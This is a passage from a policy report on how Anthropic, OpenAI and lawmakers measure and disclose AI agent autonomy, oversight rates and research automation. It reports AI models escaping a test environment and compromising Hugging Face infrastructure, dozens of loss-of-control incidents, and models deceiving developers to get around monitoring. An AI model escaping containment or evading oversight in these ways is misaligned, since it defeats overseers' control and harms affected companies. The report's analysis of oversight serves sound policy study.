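This could be because one figure is a share of daily users and the other is a share of weekly users. Suppose 100 people use Codex in a week, and 36 of them run tasks in parallel every day while the other 64 never do. If 24 of those 64 use Codex on a given day, then 36 of that day's 60 users, or 60%, run tasks in parallel, even though 64% of the week's users never do. Definitions may differ too, since Johnston and colleagues counted only turns in separate conversations that overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

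They also measured how long each person's agents ran in a day. At the 99th percentile of users, this rose by about 25% for organisational customers and 50% for individuals over the period they studied. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's turn durations because they include pauses of up to 30 minutes and add together the time of agents running simultaneously, so one person can accumulate more than 24 hours in a day.

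Johnston and colleagues show how much work people hand to Codex, but they do not report how often people approved or interrupted its actions, or how many of those actions were irreversible. OpenAI's reports for business readers contain even less information about autonomy. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reports over 5 million weekly users, about 20% of whom are knowledge workers rather than developers. Morano (2026), in *AI Adoption Deepens as Frontier Firms Scale Codex Workflows*, describes another OpenAI report, *B2B Signals*, which compares how intensively different firms use AI.

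### Other sources on customers' agents

Johnston and colleagues also describe two studies of products from Perplexity, an AI search company. One found that people used the company's browser agent for many purposes, including shopping, travel and learning. The other compared Perplexity's search product with a more autonomous agent on matched tasks, and found that the agent did substantially more of the work and finished sooner. Such comparisons help show what difference autonomy makes, which a single company-wide average cannot show.

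Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. A tool-call log would not show any of this, but interviews at 58 companies can't establish how often people step in when an agent is working.

Researchers outside the AI companies have also collected data. SWE-chat is a public dataset of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, and Johnston and colleagues note that it shows users often correcting their agents. Anyone can choose a definition of "intervention" and calculate the rate from the sessions, which none of the company reports allows. But open-source developers are unlikely to be typical of people who use agents at banks or hospitals.

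### Schedules, public data and unattended runs

Of the four main sources, only the Economic Index has appeared repeatedly with public data.

| Report | Measures of autonomy | Main omissions | Schedule | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February study | Turn duration, approvals, interruptions, apparent risk | Total activity, full sessions on the API | Plans to extend it, with no date | None announced |
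| Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions | Who makes decisions, actions per prompt | Turn duration, approval rates | None stated | None announced |
| Economic Index | Automation share, autonomy score | Approvals, interruptions | Repeated at irregular intervals | Aggregate data |
| Johnston and colleagues | Task length, daily running time, agents in parallel | Approvals, interruptions, irreversible actions | None stated | None announced |

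Anthropic released five editions of the index between February 2025 and March 2026, spaced from about six weeks to nearly six months apart. It published a sixth in June 2026, and in mid-November the index's web page still listed June 26 as its last update. Anyone can reuse the data for free with credit. The June edition added monthly figures, which should make it easier to distinguish a real trend from a change in a product's default settings.

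In spring 2026, Anthropic also let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage, using the same privacy-preserving tool as its own researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) names the groups as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. This goes further than publishing a dataset, because outsiders can ask questions that Anthropic had not thought of or would rather not ask. But Anthropic chose the groups, and the program was a pilot that gives no one a lasting right of access.

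None of these reports gives good figures on coding agents that run with nobody present. Both of Anthropic's Claude Code analyses cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive runs, such as those a script starts, from their running times. Anthropic's API sample may include unattended runs, but only as separate tool calls. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic describes the non-interactive use it left out as "a substantial share of activity" and calls finding a way to measure it a priority. Until companies measure this use, their published run lengths will describe the agents that people are most likely to be watching.

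## What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about the agents they use themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI also use agents internally to write code, run experiments and help build their next models. In 2026, the two companies reported more closely on these agents than on any others. This is partly because a company that uses its own agents is the developer, deployer and user at once, so it can follow a task from the first request to the finished result. It also has only its own secrets to protect, rather than its customers' as well.

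The larger reason is concern about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" and supported the warning with internal data. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Anthropic had not shared such data before. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that people need to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading companies to have a meaningful say in how AI develops.

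Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company then published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how people oversee agents and where computing power goes. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents these as the measurements a coordinated slowdown would need.

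Experts at a 2025 workshop disagreed about how much is at stake in automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises their views. Some thought automation could speed up AI development dramatically and lead to extreme risks, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Neither side could settle the matter without data that only the companies had.

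### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic used a six-level automation scale, from AL0 to AL5, to measure how much of its research and development AI does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had proposed the scale in June. At AL0, people work without AI, and AL1 and AL2 cover lighter kinds of help. At AL3, called "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At AL4, called "AI leads", an agent does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. AL5 is full autonomy.

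In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the kinds of work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. So more than 64% must have been at AL3, one level below the work Claude led. Because the scale has only six levels, a small improvement in agents or slightly looser supervision could move much of that work to AL4, and the share Claude leads would jump again.

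Anthropic published its method along with the results. According to a short Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

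This is far more evidence than Anthropic used in February, when it judged that its latest model couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. But in the newer study, Anthropic's own model rated how much Anthropic relies on its models. Written records could also mislead any rater. If two researchers agree on a plan over lunch and one of them types a short request to Claude, the record contains only the request and the agent's long piece of work, so Claude may appear to have led a task whose main idea came from people.

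A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the more basic objection that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people lead 100 tasks a week, and agents then lead 35 minor experiments that nobody would have bothered to run without them. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people still lead the same 100. The real rise at Anthropic probably also includes some replacement of human work, but the 26% figure doesn't show how much.

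Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's task list includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could therefore hand safety decisions over to agents without changing its score.

### Fifty reviews a week

Anthropic also reported that in August an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, out of more than a billion. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

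Whether 50 is a lot depends on how many transcripts there were, and Anthropic did not publish the total. Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from another of the company's figures, that its system flags one to two transcripts in every thousand:

| | If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is flagged | If 2 in 1,000 are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts per week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All transcripts per week | 100 million | 50 million |
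| Transcripts that people review | 50 | 50 |
| Share that people review | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

People therefore reviewed between one in two million and one in a million transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the only one this calculation covers. Reporting that people reviewed one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts would have been just as accurate and much more flattering to Anthropic.

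The tiny percentage covers only dedicated safety reviews. It excludes the times when Anthropic employees read the code or reports they asked their agents for. However, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half of their working week.

Each transcript may also cover only a little work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. If these agents ran continuously and produced all of the 50 to 100 million transcripts, each transcript would cover only three to six minutes of work. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not describe the same set of agents. But if transcripts are that short, many are probably fragments of longer jobs, and a person who reviews one sees only part of the job.

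Anthropic measured how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from July 13 to July 20. Outsiders could check this more easily than the automation ratings, and Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. However, one week is a short sample. If safety research used 10 units out of 100, and a new training run added another 100, its share would fall from 10% to 5% without anyone doing less safety work. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share is a poor guide to overall effort.

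### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI's best-known figure is that, by November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been 3.14 in mid-August, according to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026).

An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 agent workdays per human workday is nearly 46 hours, or about two agents running day and night. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, asks whether the August figure shows only that a machine can work 24 hours a day while a person works eight, since a single agent that never stops would score 3. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or better models. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds as much to the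 figure as one that spends eight hours fixing it. As with turn durations, a faster model would lower the figure.

OpenAI had already warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such metrics. In November it published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which also covers how researchers divide their time, what they think of the agents, and how many experiments they run. These figures help readers judge whether the extra running time is useful, although running more experiments does not necessarily improve their quality.

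The November data also include success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. A regulator who saw only the 46% figure might not realize how much success varied by task.

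### Why the two companies' figures cannot be compared

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do agents work? | About 30,000 agents at once (August) | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (November) | A total and a ratio |
| How much do they do alone? | Claude leads 26% of the work (August) | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks (November) | Who leads the work, and whether agents succeed |
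| How much do people review? | About 0.00005% to 0.0001% of transcripts | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding runs escalated for review (March) | Different units, dates and stages of review |

Converting Anthropic's 30,000 agents into OpenAI's unit requires knowing how many staff Anthropic has and how many hours the agents ran. If all 30,000 ran around the clock, they would log 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day, which is 30 per person for a staff of 3,000 or nine per person for a staff of 10,000.

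Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, the hours of interactive agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. OpenAI's ratio for the same month was 3.14, but these figures don't show which company relies more on its agents, because OpenAI's covers only its research organisation and Anthropic's leaves out agents that run without a user present. Pistillo and colleagues also quote a finding from the same Anthropic study that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the 6 to 1 includes this waiting, agents were actively working for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour, which would put Anthropic's ratio below OpenAI's.

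The figures on how autonomously agents work would be the easiest to make comparable. Both companies group tasks using the same Epoch AI list, but OpenAI reports how often agents succeed rather than their automation levels. An agent may succeed at nearly every check on a training run even though a researcher directs each one, while an agent that leads a whole project may still fail. If both companies published both measures for each category, readers could compare their figures directly.

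The share of records reviewed appears to be between 10 and 200 times as large at OpenAI as at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues inferred OpenAI's figure from a report that the company published in March. That figure covers coding runs that were escalated for review, whereas Anthropic's covers transcripts that people actually reviewed. Differences in how much work each record covers could account for much of the gap. Suppose that each company runs a million jobs and reviews one record. If one company keeps a single record per job and the other splits each job into 20 records, the first reports a review rate of 0.0001% and the second 0.000005%.

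### Fourteen metrics from March 2026

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* appeared before most of these figures and proposes 14 metrics, on the principle that no single one is reliable. Five come from experiments, such as tests of how well AI does research tasks alone and alongside people, and two come from staff surveys. The other seven come from a company's own operations and accounts. They include how researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects, and which actions agents may take without approval.

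The metrics are meant to reveal what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap because agents produce more work for people to check, or narrow it because they free up researchers' time, some of which could go into checking. Records of how researchers spend their time could help show which is happening, especially alongside the defect rate, while a count of agents can't. If people spent less time checking and defects rose, a company would have good reason to worry, but if defects fell, the agents might have become more reliable.

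Some of the metrics have their own weaknesses. For example, one metric is the share of research spending that goes to computing power rather than staff. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a share of 80%. A rise in this share could mean that agents are replacing researchers or that chips have become more expensive. The paper also predicts that companies will publish strong test results voluntarily but may leave out weak ones.

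The paper recommends that companies report to governments confidentially, possibly with their figures combined into industry-wide totals. It suggests starting with four metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Industry totals would protect each company's secrets but would also hide any company that had handed much more over to AI than its rivals had.

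OpenAI's November report covers some of the same topics, including researchers' time, their views of the agents, and the cost of agents relative to human labour. Anthropic's September measurements include how computing power is divided. Companies can evidently produce several of these figures.

### Apollo Research's case for a common standard

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published in November by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues object to company-wide shares such as the 26% because these can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

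Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The company would report 26% whether those tasks were spread evenly or concentrated in a few lines. With an even spread, AI would lead two or three tasks in each line and people would lead the rest. But AI could also lead all ten tasks in two of the lines and six tasks elsewhere. In those two lines, agents would lead everything from choosing the experiment to interpreting the result, and their findings could improve the next generation of agents.

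Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each category of task, and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. This seems worth having, though flagged research may still have human oversight, since at AL4 a person supervises and approves the results. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as one line of research, or they could avoid the flag by merging a fully AI-led project with one that people lead.

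The other measures they propose concern how well people review and decide, where existing figures mostly concern how much agents do:

| Subject | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Review | Share of deliberately planted flaws that both automated monitors and people miss |
| Speed of response | Time from an agent's action until people have dealt with the problem |
| Choice of research | Computing power that agents can allocate to experiments without approval |
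| Major decisions | Which decisions the company reserves for people, and any that an agent made anyway |
| Human judgement | Share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people reject |

Planting flaws would measure how often review catches problems, which the review rate doesn't show. Reviewing 50 well-chosen transcripts a week could be more useful than reviewing 5,000 poorly chosen ones. Pistillo and colleagues compare the test to airport security, where US officials project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to measure how many they spot. They acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably look better than everyday performance.

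The measure of human judgement is a response to evidence that people tend to accept what agents suggest. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of participants' choices matched the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. It is unclear from this figure alone how many of those choices participants would have made anyway, but it is high enough that a formal approval is weak evidence that a person made the decision.

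Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies now disclose information "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly write a first common standard and then revise it. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended that the state require reports similar to Anthropic's. Outside access has not been enough on its own, since Anthropic redacted most of the most important evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

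Revising the standard would matter because these measures become less useful as they approach 100%. Claude already wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in June, and the company gave the same "more than 90%" in November. The share of work at AL3 or above is also over 90%. Neither measure can rise much further, however much more the agents take over, so a standard based on either would soon show almost no change.

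The two companies have made more progress towards a shared measure of how strong their models are. In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on common measures. Loss is a property of the model, however, and does not measure how many agents a company runs or how closely it supervises them.

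## What American frontier AI laws and bills require about use

Anthropic and OpenAI published these figures by choice, and state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) do not require them to continue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to report how long their agents run, how often people intervene or how many actions the agents take. A California bill from December 2026 comes closer because it would require monthly figures, but these would cover computing power rather than what agents do.

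### Whom SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

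Both tests concern the company that trains the model. A bank that runs ten thousand agents on Claude has no duties under SB 53, and neither does the firm that built those agents, unless it also trains frontier models. The law leaves out deployers, which often have the fullest records of how agents behave.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a model, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", will carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. To qualify, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Legislators evidently saw the absence of supervision as part of the danger, but they did not require anyone to measure how often models operate unsupervised.

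### Intended uses and internal use

SB 53 comes closest to addressing use in its transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must list the model's languages, its types of output, any general restrictions on its use and its "intended uses". Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

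Intended uses are only the uses the company expects. A developer could write "software engineering and office work" and comply with the law, even if a fifth of its customers' agents later traded cryptocurrency. Reporting actual use by the deadline is difficult, because few people outside the company have used a model by the day of its release. A report on an updated model could include figures on how people used the previous version, but the law doesn't require this and only encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

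SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model to third parties, so a company could use a new model internally for months without publishing one. Separately, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

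Some of the figures that Anthropic published in September would fit well in these summaries. The share of agents' transcripts that people review, for example, bears on whether a company would notice an agent evading its control. But the law doesn't specify what evidence a summary should contain, so a company could send a page of reasoning without any figures. The public couldn't tell, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Even within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need may see them.

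The state has not set up a channel for routine statistics either. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies to an online portal for two kinds of submission: the internal-use summaries and incident reports.

### Incident reports without a total

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

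- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

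This definition may miss serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. One reason is that if nobody was hurt and the damage was under $1 billion, only SB 53's provision on deception could apply, and a model can escape from a test environment without deceiving its developer.

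OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Even if SB 53 had required a report on all 80 incidents, Cal OES could not have calculated how often they happen without knowing how many times the models ran.

From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the governor and the legislature, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not give it the total number of runs, which it would need to calculate how often incidents occur. Anonymity will also be hard to preserve with so few companies. If two developers report five incidents between them, each can subtract its own from the total and learn the other's number, so Cal OES may have to keep the report vague.

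| What SB 53 requires | When | Who receives it | What it must contain about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | At each release | The public | Intended uses and restrictions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Cal OES, in confidence | Nothing specific |
| Critical incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Cal OES or another authority | An account of one event |
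| State incident report | Yearly from 2027 | The governor and legislature | Combined information on incidents, without total activity |

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, a company that voluntarily disclosed how long its agents run in one transparency report could redact those figures from the next if it could argue that they had become a trade secret.

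### How a voluntary promise can become binding

SB 53 could still give legal force to some figures that it does not require. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The developer must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

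Suppose a developer's framework promised to publish, every quarter, how often staff stop the agents that work on its research. If the company then quietly stopped publishing the figure, it would be breaking the law, even though the law doesn't itself require the figure. It could legally drop the promise by revising the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation even for the smallest of the large developers.

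The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published a falsely high review rate for its internal agents could face a penalty, even though it had no duty to publish one. The ban probably doesn't cover figures such as the median turn duration for ordinary customers, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

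### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The agreed version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

METR (2026) compared the laws of California and New York with Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's rules, and found that they cover incident reporting, model evaluations, safety and security measures, internal governance and whistleblower protection. The list does not include statistics on ordinary use. New York's regulators should hear sooner than California's that an agent has caused serious harm, but without such statistics they won't know how many similar agents were running at the time.

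The Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, many of which could tell it a lot about the agents they deploy. The RAISE Act does not require them to, because its duties fall on developers of frontier models.

### Why legislators stopped there

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill on the same companies, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the result as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". SB 53 still selects companies by the size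 of their models and their revenue, so it doesn't address Newsom's objection about use.

The main argument for light regulation is that nobody knew enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government a way to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

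An agency could keep up with those changes by revising its measures each year. SB 53 already requires something similar of California's Department of Technology, which must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." These definitions determine which companies have to report, but no agency is responsible for updating what they report.

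The legislature also considered the cost to industry. In its findings, it expressed a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. For those companies, much of SB 53 made an existing practice mandatory. No comparable practice existed for agents in September 2025, and Anthropic's study of run lengths and interruptions came out almost five months later.

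In SB 53's findings, the California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but lets each company choose its own tests and measures, so two developers can comply and still publish assessments that nobody can compare.

Legislators relied on incident reports to monitor what happens after a model's release. They kept the reports confidential because the details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reason is strong for a report that explains how a model broke out of its test environment, but much weaker for a monthly count of agent runs.

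### California's November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order convening four outside experts to advise on updating California's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and Cal OES, and released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises proposals under which the state would set baseline safety standards and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of safety incident. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and could also limit recursive self-improvement.

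The summary also lists "transparency into automated AI R&D and RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research read the recommendations more specifically, as a call for mandatory reporting of automation levels, the scale Anthropic used when it found that Claude led 26% of its research work. The governor's wording would cover such reporting, but a company could also provide "transparency" by describing in general terms how its researchers use agents.

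The law's drafters would therefore have to decide whether companies must report numbers, and to whom. Companies could publish their automation levels, as Anthropic did, or send them to Cal OES in confidence with the existing summaries of internal risk. Confidential reports would help the state decide when to limit self-improvement, but would not help outsiders judge whether the state had set the right limit.

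Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Monthly reports on computing power

On December 7, state legislators introduced two bills that would carry out the November recommendations and in places go beyond them, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of both. They were among more than a dozen AI bills introduced that day. White expects work on them to begin in earnest on January 4, 2027 (*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

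SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, from Senator Josh Becker, is the more novel bill for reporting. It would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, which independent evaluators would verify. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the reports as dividing this use among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a company can devote to recursive self-improvement, and require companies to wait before using a new model internally to train other models. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five companies moving fastest.

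This is much stronger reporting than anything in SB 53. The figures would be public, regular and independently checked, whereas Anthropic's published split covered a single week in July. But they would show little about autonomy. Suppose a company spends 20% of its computing power on reducing risk, 50% on research and development and 30% on customers. In January, research agents use 5 of the 50 percentage points for research and development, and training runs and other experiments use the rest. By June, the agents use 25. Both months' reports would show the same three-way split, even though the agents' share had grown fivefold.

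The customer share has the same weakness. A company could use the same computing power to answer millions of short questions or to run a smaller number of agents overnight without supervision. Adding a line for agents' computing power, split between internal and customer use, would reveal both changes. Even then, the state would need figures on approvals and interruptions to learn how closely people supervised the agents.

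Using a figure as a legal limit also makes companies care more about how they classify their work. Research that makes a model better at following instructions can make it both safer and more capable. A company close to its cap would have a reason to count all of that research as safety work, and the evaluators would have to decide whether that was correct. Mowshowitz supports the bill but reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, has mixed feelings about it because it uses fractional caps on computing power.

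The other bill, AB 1, introduced by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53 directly. It would lower the threshold for covered models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, place evaluators inside AI companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. If it becomes law, companies' risk assessments under SB 53 would presumably have to cover the automation of research, and automation levels would be obvious evidence to include.

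The evaluators might matter more, because a person working inside a company with access to its logs could calculate an intervention rate without waiting for the company to choose a definition. Anthropic had already announced in September that it would give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures such as its automation levels. As with the safety frameworks in SB 53, legislators would be making one developer's voluntary practice a duty for its competitors.

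Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe backs both bills, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too. These are the views of individual employees, and their companies may still lobby for something weaker. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), Becker's reason for the bill is that self-improving AI could produce "an explosive growth in capabilities" that people could not control. Run lengths and intervention rates for ordinary customers have little bearing on that fear, which may be why the California debate has centred on computing power.

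### Federal bills and voluntary arrangements

Under SB 53, Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules, and no part of the law applies where federal law overrides it. But White notes that in December 2026 Congress still seemed unable to agree on rules for AI safety.

The federal bills that come closest to reporting on agents would collect quite different things:

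| Bill | What it would collect | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Entries in a registry | How much each agent does and how closely people supervise it |
| Bill by Rep. George Whitesides (August 2026) | Information from monitoring self-improving AI | How customers use agents |
| Hawley–Warner bill | Quarterly reports on AI's effect on jobs | What the AI did, and with how much supervision |

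The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner is the most instructive because it would apply to employers that deploy AI as well as its developers. Large companies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, because of AI. This shows that some legislators are willing to demand regular statistics from deployers when voters care about the subject. But these statistics might not show how much work agents do. For example, an insurer could let agents decide most of its claims, move its claims staff to other work, and report no layoffs.

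These bills and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) will lapse if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Supporters would have to reintroduce any that lapse.

Some outside proposals also would not require companies to publish figures. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that AI companies publicly share information on trends in the automation of AI research. It wanted Congress to legislate on other subjects: incident reports, whistleblower protection, the specifications that describe how models should behave, and how companies manage the risks of automated research. Under this plan, a company would have to explain how it controlled its research agents but could choose whether to publish how much of the research they did.

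The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. At that stage, officials cannot yet see how customers will use a model.

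Companies may also have agreed to share data on use after release. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process were confidential. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. If federal officials receive figures on how autonomously agents operate, neither the public nor the states can use them.

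## The EU AI Act: logs kept but not published

Unlike the American laws, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require companies to keep records of what some AI systems do in ordinary use. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to log events automatically, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act doesn't require companies to turn the logs into statistics on autonomy, and it gives the public no right to see them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the logging duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

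### What companies must record and keep

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system professionally. If a software firm builds an agent on Claude that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the software firm is the agent's provider and the supermarket chain is its deployer. Anthropic provides only the underlying model, for which the Act has separate rules.

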